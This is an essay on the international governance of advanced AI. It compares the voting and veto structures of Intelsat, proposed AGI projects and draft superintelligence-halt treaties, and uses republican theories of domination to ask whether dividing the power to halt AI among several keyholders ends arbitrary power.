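In the early 1960s the United States could have built a global communications satellite network alone, but it chose a joint project, largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The members of the new organisation, Intelsat, paid for the satellites and voted in proportion to their expected use of them.

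The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61 votes out of 100, though Forethought puts the figure at 60.1. Britain has 8.4, France and West Germany have 6.1 each, and Vatican City has 0.05.

The agreement listed fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches. A decision on any of them required at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in all. After sixty days without a decision, the margin for some of these matters fell to 8.5, so 69.5 votes were enough.

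| Members in favour | Votes | Enough at first (73.5)? | Enough after 60 days (69.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | No | No |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| United States, France and West Germany | 73.2 | No | Yes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Every member except the United States | 39.0 | No | No |

The United States therefore had a veto over all fourteen matters but could not decide any of them alone. To block an American proposal, the other members needed more than 26.5 of their 39 votes. The Europeans had 30.5 between them, enough to block if they stayed together, but on the matters with the lower margin they could block for only sixty days. After that, blocking took more than 30.5 votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly the 8.5 votes the Americans needed to win. The United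 States had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe, Forethought notes, and that choice helped it as much as the voting rule did.

Matters outside the list needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could outvote everyone else combined. An American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, also managed the system from day to day. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

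### How the United States lost its veto

The 1964 agreement was temporary. It limited newcomers to 17% of the votes, which kept the American share above half however many countries joined. The permanent rules took effect in February 1973 and barred any member from casting more than 40% of the votes (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, 1981).

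Under these rules, a substantive decision could pass with the approval of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. Suppose there were twenty governors and the American one had 40% of the votes. The other nineteen would fall short of two thirds, but any seventeen of them could pass a decision over American objections. The United States now needed three other governors to join it to block a decision.

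The United States could have prevented this change, because the permanent agreement needed the approval of members with two thirds of the votes and the United States still had more than half. The temporary agreement would have stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it. But in 1964 the United States had promised to renegotiate in return for a quick agreement on favourable terms. According to Forethought, everyone had expected the American technical lead to shrink, and the American negotiators had expected to give up some control later.

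### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AI but warns that many details are probably wrong. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that stopped training the most advanced models would receive 10% between them, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could also buy shares, but only countries would vote.

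The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone, since these would need only a simple majority. Forethought wants the Americans to "call the shots day to day" because this would make the plan more acceptable to them and keep it from getting stuck in bureaucracy. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include which company develops the AI, what values it should have, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. The United States could veto any of them, because everyone else's votes would fall short of two thirds. Any four founders acting together could also block one.

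The United States could meet the two-thirds rule by itself if companies bought the whole 23%. Only 77% of the shares would then carry votes, and the American 52% would make up 67.5% of those. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the American share of the votes as well as of the ownership. Otherwise, only the need for six founders would restrain the United States, and the draft treaty attached to the plan omits that requirement.

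The draft also gives the United States considerable power over AI development outside the project. Members would need the organisation's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The draft's list of major decisions does not include granting this approval or changing the limit. On a plain reading, the United States could decide alone whether a British or Japanese company may train such a model, and so could halt large training runs in allied countries. Enforcing the agreement is on the list, so the United States could veto any enforcement against itself.

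Forethought's proposal would give the allies some physical protection in return. Half the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, and six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt them. The leaders of all nine could also use kill switches in the data centres if the United States tried to seize the centres once AGI existed.

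It is unclear whether any one founder could use a kill switch alone to stop the project. If so, with the 10% error rate from the earlier example, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of the nine would order a halt when none was needed. If the switch required six founders, the United States and any three allies could block its use. The switch also could not retrieve decrypted weights that someone had already copied elsewhere.

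The draft treaty includes a promise to renegotiate, as Intelsat's did. The members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Waiting helped America's allies in the 1960s because they expected to catch up, but it could hurt them this time if AGI greatly strengthened the country that controlled most of the project's decisions. Forethought's 2025 report acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its lead is growing.

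### Partnerships with and without Washington

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies more on controlling the supply of chips. Each country would regulate its own large training runs, and an international agency would monitor how well it did so. Countries without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced AI chips. A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs at highly secure sites.

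The United States would lead the partnership, but the power to refuse certification might matter more than any vote. A country that lost its certificate could keep running its existing chips but would get no new ones, so its AI industry would gradually fall behind. Belfield also points out that many steps in making these chips each depend on one to three companies. Any country that hosts one of those companies could cut off the supply, whatever its voting share.

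*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies, without the United States or China, that would pool their chips, researchers and data. The members would try to avoid depending on data centres that are abroad or foreign-owned. This would protect them if a foreign government cut off their access to AI, as US Commerce Secretary Lutnick did in June 2026.

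The partnership would start far behind. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000, and the other G7 countries 79,000 combined. Abecassis and colleagues think that pooling resources and choosing research directions carefully could make up for much of the gap. If they are right, the partnership would make its members less dependent on a foreign actor with the power to halt development, but a worldwide halt would then also need the partnership's cooperation.

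### Two drafts of a halt treaty

Two draft treaties would instead ban everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Both would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval.

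The book's draft creates an agency under a council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten. Each council member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. In the November draft, the council has only two members at first, the United States and China, and both must agree to any new decision. They could add other states later.

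| Decision | Who must agree: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Who must agree: Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a medium-sized training run | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors, both in writing |
| Keep an emergency change to the limits after 30 days | A majority of the council members voting | Both the United States and China |
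| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | A majority of the council | Both the United States and China |
| Find that a state has broken the agreement | A majority of the council | Both the United States and China |
| Amend the agreement | Every member state | Both the United States and China |

The drafts treat an unanswered request in opposite ways. Under the book's draft, a medium-sized training run can go ahead if the agency does not reply within thirty days, though the agency can keep asking for more time. The November draft requires two written approvals before the run can begin, so a French laboratory would need permission from both Washington and Beijing, and either could block the run by not answering.

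The technical body that administers the November agreement can order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities, but either the United States or China can veto its decisions. China could therefore prevent an American run from starting, but once it had let the run start, the United States could veto a pause.

In both drafts, the head of the agency or technical body can change the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change expires after thirty days unless it is extended. In the November draft, either the United States or China could block the extension of an emergency restriction, even if the danger remained. The book's draft requires only a majority of those voting, so if the minimum ten of the fifteen members attended, six could extend the restriction.

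### Who could end the halt

Neither treaty has an end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have had years of success in solving alignment problems and agree on which methods work, but they leave the exact conditions open. Since the United States and China would both have to agree to lift the halt, either could keep it in place indefinitely. Other countries could propose amendments, but the two governments could reject them, and could adopt any amendment without anyone else's consent.

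In the book's draft, any member state can block an amendment, so a single government could keep the formal ban on superintelligence in place forever. The training limits are much easier to change, because the head of the agency can propose raising them and a majority of the council can approve. A majority that wanted to resume large training runs could therefore permit them while the ban formally remained in force.

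### Acting without a vote

The November draft gives the United States and China the kind of veto that Bernard Baruch wanted to abolish in 1946. If China accused the United States of secretly building superintelligence, the United States could block both an inspection and a formal finding, whereas under the book's draft it could be outvoted on both.

But neither draft requires a vote before a state uses force. Any member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, may take "protective actions" to stop it, including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies a state should first try measures such as sanctions. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. The council reviews the action afterwards.

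Legally, this is a 1-of-n power to stop AI development, so the most alarmed state decides, but it would be usable mainly by countries with strong armed forces or skilled hackers. New Zealand would have the same legal right as the United States to disable a Chinese data centre but far less ability to do it. Under the November draft, the later review also does little to restrain the two leading powers, since each could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

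Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, so it is better to specify when force is acceptable. They have a point, because a government that truly expected extinction would not wait for a vote. But under the draft, everyone else would also be expected to treat an attack as legitimate before anyone independent has examined the evidence.

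### Charters compared with locks

A charter can require officials to explain their decisions and give others ways to challenge them. Under both drafts, a state that uses force must publicly declare its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. If one member questions another's conduct, the other must reply within five days. The council can take up the dispute if the reply does not settle it. The council can also dismiss the head of the agency or technical body. In the book's draft this takes a two-thirds vote, but in the November draft either the United States or China could keep a favoured official in office.

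Members of an organisation can also settle disputes about what its rules mean. Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, the board's chair decided whether a question was substantive or procedural, which determined how many votes it needed. Two thirds of the governors voting could overrule the chair. Forethought's draft has no such rule, so the United States might use its majority to treat a major decision as an ordinary one.

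A charter is also easier to correct than hardware. Intelsat's members removed the American veto without replacing any satellites. If engineers had built the voting rule into the equipment, as some designers propose to do with the keys in AI chips, the old rule would have lasted as long as the equipment.

None of this helps much against a government that refuses to comply. Both drafts require a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but its soldiers could keep them out. The other members would then have to choose between sanctions, force and giving in. If AI chips needed regular signatures from several governments, those governments could stop the chips by withholding their signatures, without anyone entering the building. But they could also do this to extort money.

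The obvious remedy is to combine the two, so that people decide under a charter and locks carry out the decision. Scher and colleagues consider this but leave it out of their draft. One option they mention is for the United States and China to install kill switches in each other's large data centres, which either could use to shut off the other's chips permanently. Another is for all new AI chips to need continuing approval from several parties. Renewable approval seems much safer, because the parties could renew the chips' licences if a halt turned out to be a mistake, whereas chips disabled by a kill switch could not be restored.

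A combined system also has to require the same consent in its voting rules and its encryption. The voting rules in Forethought's plan let the United States veto the release of a model's weights, but the encryption requires only the parts held by any six of the nine founders. Six allies could therefore combine their parts and decrypt the weights without American consent.

Adi Shamir's secret sharing method could fix this. The United States would get four shares and each ally one, and decrypting the weights would take nine of the twelve. The United States would then need five allies, and all eight allies together would be one share short. But any nine shares would recover the weights, even if the founders had not held a proper vote.

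## Does dividing the keys end arbitrary power?

Thresholds, locks and charters can all stop one party from halting AI development alone. It is harder to say whether they also free everyone else from arbitrary power. The hopeful case goes like this:

1. Anyone who can halt AI at will dominates the people a halt would affect.
2. If a halt needs several keys, nobody can halt AI at will.
3. So no single party dominates those people.
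4. No group of keyholders dominates them either.
5. So dividing the keys ends the domination.

Step 3 follows from premise 2. Step 5 also depends on premise 4, which is the weakest part of the argument, though the first two premises are weaker than they look.

### Halting "at will"

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) treats unchecked power over some choices as worse than unchecked power over others, a distinction missing from the example of the kindly master. Someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving the chooser about it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. A power to interfere is clearly objectionable when it reaches the "basic liberties". These are choices that matter for a good life in a given society and that everyone can make at the same time, such as speaking, moving house, managing one's own affairs and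 making contracts.

Training the largest AI models does not fit easily on that list. If the people who fear extinction are right, one developer's freedom to train such a model endangers everyone else's liberties, so it is not a freedom that everyone can enjoy together. A single actor with the power to stop only those training runs might therefore not dominate anyone in the relevant sense.

Actual powers to stop AI development are broader. The US order of June 2026 cut people off from models they were already using, and a lock on AI chips could stop a hospital's computers. An actor that halted other AI programmes but continued its own might also become strong enough to interfere with almost anything. Premise 1 is true of powers like these. It would be false of a narrower power only if someone other than the holder could keep that power narrow.

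Whether premise 2 is true depends on the design. It is false if AI development needs unanimous permission to start, because each keyholder can then halt it alone. If development instead continues unless two of three keyholders order a halt, nobody can halt it alone at first, but once one keyholder has signed an order, either of the others can complete it at will. A keyholder who is always willing to sign against a rival has much the same effect as one who has already signed.

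If nobody has signed and nobody wants to, step 3 holds, but step 5 still does not follow. Imagine two brothers who inherit an enslaved man under a will that forbids either from punishing him without the other's consent. Neither can punish him at will, yet he is still a slave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone may be dominated even if nobody has total power over them. Whether dividing the keys ends arbitrary power therefore depends on whether the keyholders dominate as a group.

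### The coalition problem

Any k keyholders can act together under a k-of-n rule, so premise 4 looks false. But this reasoning may prove too much, because many groups of people in any town could also gang up on somebody. If every such group dominates its possible victims, everybody is dominated everywhere, and it would be unfair to criticise divided keys for failing to end domination that nothing could end. Dowding put an early version of this difficulty to Pettit's school in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*.

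*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) describes three masters and a slave. No master can interfere with the slave alone, but any two can together, so the masters are in effect under a 2-of-3 rule. At first, one master wants to interfere and the other two, who are kind, refuse to help. Simpson thinks each kind master plainly dominates the slave, because the interference would happen if either changed her mind. The eager master does not dominate the slave, since she can do nothing without help.

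In a second version all three masters are kind, and the slave could be harmed only if two of them stopped being kind. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated. The slave still has reason to flatter the masters, and Pettit treats the need for flattery as a sign of unfreedom. The slave is also protected only by the masters' goodwill, which Pettit does not accept as protection when there is one master. It is hard to see why it should count when there are three.

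The philosopher Niko Kolodny had suggested, without endorsing it, a test that republicans might use to resist this conclusion. Under this test, an agent has the power to interfere if the interference would happen when that agent wanted it and everyone else's wishes stayed the same. None of the three kind masters has that power. Simpson replies that the test misses powers that people hold only together. He imagines a nuclear launch that requires a president, a defence minister and a chief of staff to turn their keys simultaneously. None of them has the power to launch under Kolodny's test, but the three obviously have it together. Simpson therefore adds a second test, under which a group has a power if its members would succeed when they all wanted to act together.

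By that test, any two of three keyholders dominate anyone their halt would affect, but any two villagers who could together beat up a third also dominate that villager. Police don't solve the problem, because someone has to control them. Pettit relies on citizens to keep the state in check by being ready to resist it together, and Simpson points out that citizens strong enough to defeat a government could also crush, and so dominate, any one of their neighbours. Without that joint power, though, the state would dominate them all. Simpson concludes that freedom must rest partly on other people's virtue. Applied to AI, this means that no arrangement of keys could remove the need for decent keyholders.

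Kolodny reaches a similar point in *The Pecking Order* (2023). According to Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (2025), Kolodny objects to two features of Pettit's idea of domination: any will can dominate, including a group's, and the bare ability to interfere is enough. Together, these features imply that everyone is dominated by every group that might conceivably form. Kolodny thinks the slave's real complaint is about inferiority, meaning that another person ranks above them.

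### When a possible coalition counts

Lovett and Pettit (2019) begin their reply in *Preserving Republican Freedom* with a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her successfully, but none could do so alone. Lovett and Pettit deny that each pair dominates her, even if both members of some pair would like to attack. To act together, two people must both want to, know that they share the wish, and have a plan that both know about, such as a time and a place to meet. Random neighbours lack the shared knowledge and the plan, and they can't easily acquire them, since sounding out a stranger about a mugging is risky in a healthy society.

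Lovett and Pettit do accept that a group dominates when it lacks only the shared wish, and they call such a group a "capable" team. Their example is a café in the segregated American South, where the white customers all know that if one of them orders a Black customer out, the rest will back the order. The white customers dominate the Black customer even when none of them says anything.

This answers Simpson well for ordinary life, but it does not support premise 4. Members of a shared-key system know who the other keyholders are, how many of them must agree and how to sign, and they usually have a place to talk. The jogger's neighbours have none of this. If engineers and diplomats make joint control reliable, they will have turned the keyholders into a capable team, whatever they were before.

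Lovett and Pettit concede that Simpson's three masters are few enough to work out a joint plan easily, and that the slave has good reason to fear them, but they call this a risk of domination rather than domination itself. That distinction does not exempt keyholders, because they already have a joint plan.

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, make the point more precise with a small game. Two agents can block a third person's choice only if both contribute. Each loses something by contributing and values the block by a large or small amount. Suppose two keyholders would each gain 10 from halting a foreign company's AI project, but would each lose 3 in political trouble by signing a halt order. The first two rows below show one keyholder's result in this game. The third shows the result under a changed rule, where a lone signature stays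 secret and the signer loses nothing unless the other keyholder also signs.

| One keyholder's choice | If the other signs | If the other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sign | 0 | 0 |
| Sign openly | 7 | −3 |
| Sign secretly, with no effect until the other signs | 7 | 0 |

With open signatures there are two stable outcomes. Either both keyholders sign because each expects the other to, or both hold back because each expects the other to hold back, even if both want the halt. Ingham and Lovett say that in the second outcome the pair lacks a real ability to interfere, because a group has that ability only if its members would actually act if each cared enough, and these two would not. Most groups of strangers fail to act together for the same reason, which is why they do not dominate the people around them.

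With secret conditional signatures, signing can no longer leave a keyholder worse off than refusing, so two keyholders who both want the halt have no reason to hold back. This would be sensible in a system meant to stop a dangerous project quickly, but it would also remove the hesitation that protects everyone else from a malicious halt.

Ingham and Lovett add a second condition. A group that can act does not dominate if its members would act only if they were an "ignorable" kind of person. A kind is ignorable if nobody would behave differently after everyone learned for certain that the members were not like that. For example, your housemate may be physically able to lock you in the house, but only someone willing to go to prison for it would do so. If everyone learned for certain that your housemate was not such a person, nobody would behave differently, because everyone already acts on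 that assumption.

A husband's legal power to forbid his wife to work can affect her even if she is sure that he will never use it. Employers who are less sure may not try to recruit her, and she may then decide not to train. If everyone learned for certain that he would never interfere, she and the employers would change their plans, so the unused power affects their choices. A halting power could work in the same way. A Brazilian minister might fully trust two foreign governments that could switch off a new data centre in São Paulo, but investors might not, and the data centre would then never be built.

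### Three allies and three rivals

Suppose Brazil holds no key, and any two of three keyholders can halt a Brazilian company's AI work. In one version, the keyholders are the United States, Britain and Japan. In the other, they are the United States, China and Russia. In both, no keyholder currently wants a halt.

| Account | Do the three allies dominate? | Do the three rivals dominate? |
|---|---|---|
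| Simpson's joint test | Yes | Yes |
| Kolodny's reading of Pettit | Yes, as does every other possible group | Yes, as does every other possible group |
| Lovett and Pettit | Yes, as a capable team | Yes, if they would learn of a shared wish |
| Ingham and Lovett | Yes, if outsiders take the possibility seriously | Only if outsiders think the rivals might really agree |

The three allies fail on every account. Their officials talk constantly, the allies would know at once if two of them wanted the same halt, and Brazilian investors would be foolish to ignore them. Requiring all three signatures instead of two would change little, because the allies would rarely disagree about a Brazilian company.

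Rivals look more promising. Simpson holds that their hostility offers no protection, because it depends on what they want, which could change. But Ingham and Lovett allow outsiders to disregard a coalition if nobody would change their plans on learning that it will never form. If Washington, Moscow and Beijing could not agree on anything, Brazilian investors might reasonably ignore the risk of the three joining forces, and premise 4 would then hold.

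The history of nuclear weapons suggests that this protection is weakest where outsiders need it most. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War and an arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and required every other member to do without. India objected to the double standard and has never joined. The two superpowers disagreed about almost everything else, but each preferred a world with few nuclear powers. Governments ahead in AI might find it just as easy to agree that nobody should catch up with them. (Many people would say that the treaty made the world safer. It can have done so and still have been a case of rivals combining against those without the weapon.)

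Some republican theorists count only lasting, socially established power as domination. Gädeke (2019) separates it from "opportunistic" power, such as that of a mugger who catches you alone but whom any passer-by could stop. On this view, hackers who found a way to disable the world's AI chips for an afternoon would be dangerous but would not dominate anyone. The distinction does not exempt keyholders, because a treaty and a signature check built into every chip would make their power long-lasting.

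### Vetoes as arbitrary power

Keyholders who agree with each other can hold arbitrary power together. Where a decision has to be unanimous, a single keyholder can also hold arbitrary power by refusing.

If AI development needs permission from every keyholder, each can demand something in return for its consent. In January 1997 China used its veto in the UN Security Council to block a plan to send 155 military observers to Guatemala, where a 36-year civil war had just ended. China objected to Guatemala's recognition of Taiwan, not to the peace agreement. Ten days later, after talks with the Guatemalan government, it allowed the mission. A state with a veto over AI development could likewise ask for trade concessions or chips. If five states must each permit a project worth $100 billion and each demands $25 billion, the demands exceed the project's value and it will not go ahead, though all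 five might have gained from asking for less.

Ingham and Lovett mention a similar case in a footnote, in which a committee will dismiss an employee unless every member votes to keep her. The chance that any one member is hostile may be too small for anyone to plan around, but the chance that at least one of them is may still be large enough to change how she behaves. The same could be true of nine states that must each permit AI development.

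A veto over halts is harder to classify. A state that blocks a halt removes nobody's options, so on Pettit's definition it does not seem to interfere with anyone. But Kolodny has argued, about citizens who are supposed to restrain the state, that whoever can hold back a dangerous power can also release it by lifting the restraint. Pettit answers that citizens have shared plans for checking a government, such as elections, but no shared plan for ceasing to check it, just as drivers who follow the rules of the road have no plan for attacking cyclists.

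That answer works for millions of citizens but not for a single state with a veto, which can refuse without a plan or partners. If the dangerous project is its own, the state can expose everyone else to the danger and prevent them from stopping it by agreed means. If the project belongs to somebody else, the state is only failing to protect people. That is less clearly domination, though those people would still have strong reason to keep the state happy.

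In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. The panel had been investigating reports of North Korean arms supplies to Russia. Thirteen of the fifteen Security Council members voted to keep it, and China abstained. The sanctions had no end date and stayed in force, but the panel stopped work at the end of April. Powerful states also use the veto to protect their allies. In June 2025 the United States vetoed a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza that the other fourteen members supported.

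There are serious arguments for the Security Council's veto. The great powers would probably not have joined the UN without it, and it stops the Council from voting for war against one of them. The veto has also been slightly more constrained since April 2022, because the General Assembly must now meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. The debate can embarrass the vetoing state, but the Assembly cannot overrule the veto.

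The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth gave a veto to far more people. Any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could end the session by objecting, which usually also cancelled everything the session had already passed. Nobles valued this *liberum veto* as protection against an overbearing king or majority. For a long time, deputies who objected usually gave way in the end. But in 1652 Władysław Siciński, the deputy for Upita, refused to let the session run past its usual six weeks, and the other deputies accepted that his objection was enough to end it.

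With any deputy able to veto, only one Polish Sejm passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763. Foreign governments and rich magnates who wanted the country to stay weak could get their way by finding one deputy to object. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty to preserve the Polish constitution, including the veto. But the veto could not stop a neighbour with an army. When Russia, Prussia and Austria wanted the Sejm to approve their first partition of the country in 1773, they had it meet as a "confederation", a form of assembly that decided by majority. A deputy named Tadeusz Rejtan could not veto the partition, so he tried to block the doorway with his body. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, but it was too late. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 the Polish state no longer existed.

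Poland's small army and very powerful magnates contributed to this along with the veto. A handful of AI keyholders would also be much harder to corrupt than a whole chamber. If each person has a 1% chance of being open to bribery, a chamber of 180 deputies has an 84% chance of including at least one who is, compared with 5% for a group of five keyholders. But nobody has to bribe a keyholder that already prefers the default. Poland is more relevant as an example of how a rule meant to prevent domination by a king gave the same kind of power to anyone who could control one vote.

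### People without keys

The Polish constitution did very little for the peasants. Nobles, perhaps a tenth of the population, shared political power with unusual equality. Most other people were serfs on land that nobles or the Church controlled. Letting more nobles vote would not have given the serfs any control over their lords.

A council of AI keyholders could have the same flaw. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan for an international AI project have about 9% of the world's population. Requiring six or all nine of them to agree protects the other 91% only when the founders disagree. All nine might easily agree to reserve the best AI systems for themselves.

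One of the nine might speak up for outsiders. Canada, for instance, could refuse to approve a halt that would ruin a poor country's health service. That would help the poor country, but like the slave with three masters who has found a kind one, it would still depend on goodwill, and a Canadian election could end that.

Citizens of the countries that hold keys are not automatically better off. If they cannot remove their government, it holds the key in their name but does not answer to them. Even in a democracy, the official with the key may be unelected, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick was when he sent his letter to Anthropic.

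Kolodny's theory, a rival to Pettit's theory of freedom, also supports much of this complaint. Kolodny argues that only people can outrank people, so a person cannot be inferior to a state. But states act through officials, who are people. He thinks officials' power over others can be unobjectionable if several conditions hold, which Pettit's 2026 paper lists. Impersonal reasons must justify the power and guide its use, and the officials must be subject to their own decisions and answerable for them. The people under the power must also have equal opportunity to influence it.

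A council of nine governments would fail the last condition, because a German voter could help choose a keyholder and a Nigerian voter could not. Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is strictly necessary. But he repeats in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025) that people can be made inferior simply by having less power than others over the rest of their society. If that extends to the world as a whole, Nigerians would have a complaint even if no keyholder ever halted anything in Nigeria.

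### What the keys would need

Pettit has argued since *Republicanism* that freedom requires dividing power, and he explains why in the 2026 paper. A government is less able to pick on people if its laws are general, stable and public, and if everyone who applies them reads them in the same way. Holding the government to these standards takes separate centres of power that can check each other, including at least an independent judiciary. Republicans traditionally call this a mixed constitution.

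Five keyholders who vote on halts all do the same job, whereas in a mixed constitution one body makes the rules, another applies them, and a third decides whether the second has applied them properly. A court can strike down an order that every minister supports. A voting threshold cannot block a decision that all the keyholders support, even if it requires unanimity.

Pettit asks for more than separate bodies. A state could dominate its citizens by preventing them from leaving, by treating like cases differently, or by imposing whatever general laws it pleased. Constitutional limits and courts can deal with the first two. Preventing the third requires the people to control the government by electing it and by contesting its decisions in the courts, in the press and on the streets. They must also share this control equally enough that it protects each of them.

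A global halt on AI fits this scheme badly in one respect. People may leave a free state, but a halt would fail if developers could escape it by moving, so the other protections would have to be stronger to compensate.

Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for judging whether control is shared well enough. Suppose the government decides to build a prison next to your house. If the system works as it should, you have reason to think you were merely unlucky, rather than the target of officials' hostility or indifference. The system can pass even if some officials did dislike you, as long as the proper procedure would have led to the same result without them.

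Suppose keyholders halt a company's training run in São Paulo. The company could see the halt as bad luck if the keyholders were applying a published limit that had already stopped an American run and an independent panel had examined the evidence, but not if the keyholders' own companies were running larger models at the time. Even with a published limit and an independent panel, Brazilians would have reason to complain if they had no say in setting the limit.

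Narrowing the keyholders' job would also help. Pettit distinguishes a group that decides for itself what to do as situations arise from one that only carries out ready-made plans in a limited set of situations. A town council is the first kind of group, while the lifeguards it hires are the second, with one plan for a swimmer caught in a current and another for a swimmer with cramp. But lifeguards would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Keyholders who may halt any AI project they agree is dangerous have that kind of power. It would be safer if they could act only when a model had failed a specified test, though they might then be unable to stop a danger that nobody had foreseen.

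For step 5 to hold, then, the keys would need at least these additions:

- rules, fixed in advance, on what justifies a halt or a refusal of permission, which apply to the keyholders' own projects too
- an independent court or panel, open to people from countries without keys, that can reverse both halts and refusals
- limits on the keyholders' powers that they cannot remove by agreeing among themselves
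- a way for everyone affected to choose and remove the people who write the rules, with roughly equal influence

Review by a panel need not make halts too slow, since a halt order could take effect at once and lapse unless the panel confirmed it within a few weeks. This would give the panel a veto over continuing the halt, so its members would need the same scrutiny as the keyholders.

Equal influence is much harder to achieve. One vote per country would give the roughly ten thousand people of Tuvalu as much say as 1.4 billion Indians. Votes in proportion to population would give India and China together more than a third of the total, and Chinese citizens have little control over how their government votes. A directly elected world body would avoid both problems, but few governments would hand it control over AI.

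Someone must also enforce the limits. Within a country, Pettit and Lovett rely on citizens to protest against abuses. These citizens know that others will back them, have organisations ready to lead them, and remember past successes. Ingham and Lovett likewise expect officials to respect the law because enough voters would punish them for breaking it. Nigerians and Brazilians cannot vote a foreign keyholder out of office, and a protest in Lagos would not greatly worry an official in Washington or Beijing. The Nigerian and Brazilian governments would have to act for their citizens by withholding something the keyholders needed.

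Domination comes in degrees, so the easier additions would be worth having even without the harder ones. A company that knew which rule it had broken, and could take its case to a panel the keyholders did not control, would be much less at their mercy than Anthropic was at Lutnick's in June 2026.

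## Who can override the lock, withhold consent or leave

Published rules, courts and voters could limit what keyholders do with their keys, but these limits would matter much less if a keyholder could halt AI development in some other way. For example, a state that hands out keys to a lock on AI chips still has laws, companies and an army that it could use to halt development without the lock.

### Powers outside the lock

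Suppose the United States and four allies each hold a key to a licensing system for AI chips, and a chip stops only if all five refuse to renew its licence. The United States cannot use the lock on its own to stop a French company's chips, but it has other ways to hurt the company.

The United States could order American firms to stop serving French customers, much as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did with foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Congress could repeal the laws that allow this, but a later Congress could pass them again. The United States could also refuse to sell the company new chips. This would work more slowly, because the chips the company already has would keep working, and it would need help from the other countries in the supply chain.

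A state can use military force without anyone else's signature. A treaty can forbid strikes on data centres, but states would still have the missiles to carry them out. Much better AI would be another source of power, since a state that had it might break into other countries' data centres or find flaws in the lock that nobody else could find. This power is especially hard to share in advance because it would come from the same work that the lock is supposed to govern.

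Sharing the keys would still remove a state's most convenient way to stop AI development alone, which is to let a licence lapse. That is easier and quieter than an export ban, which is public and which a company can challenge in court, or a missile strike, which risks war. But a state will prefer to share the powers it would miss least, as the United States did when it gave Britain a key to sixty missiles and kept thousands of other weapons.

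If a state agreed to share control of its AI, other states would want proof that it had given up some of that control. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not reliably check rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then, mostly for political reasons. States could therefore confirm that a rival's data centres were under shared control well before they could confirm much about its armed forces.

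### A chip maker's word

Keyholders also have to trust whoever builds the lock. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. According to a news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the regulator complained of "serious security issues" and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. As reported, the regulator based its accusation on the experts' statements rather than on a test of the chip.

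Nvidia replied on 5 August with a post in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It said its chips, which medical scanners and air-traffic radar depend on, "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for built-in tracking or shutdown, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*).

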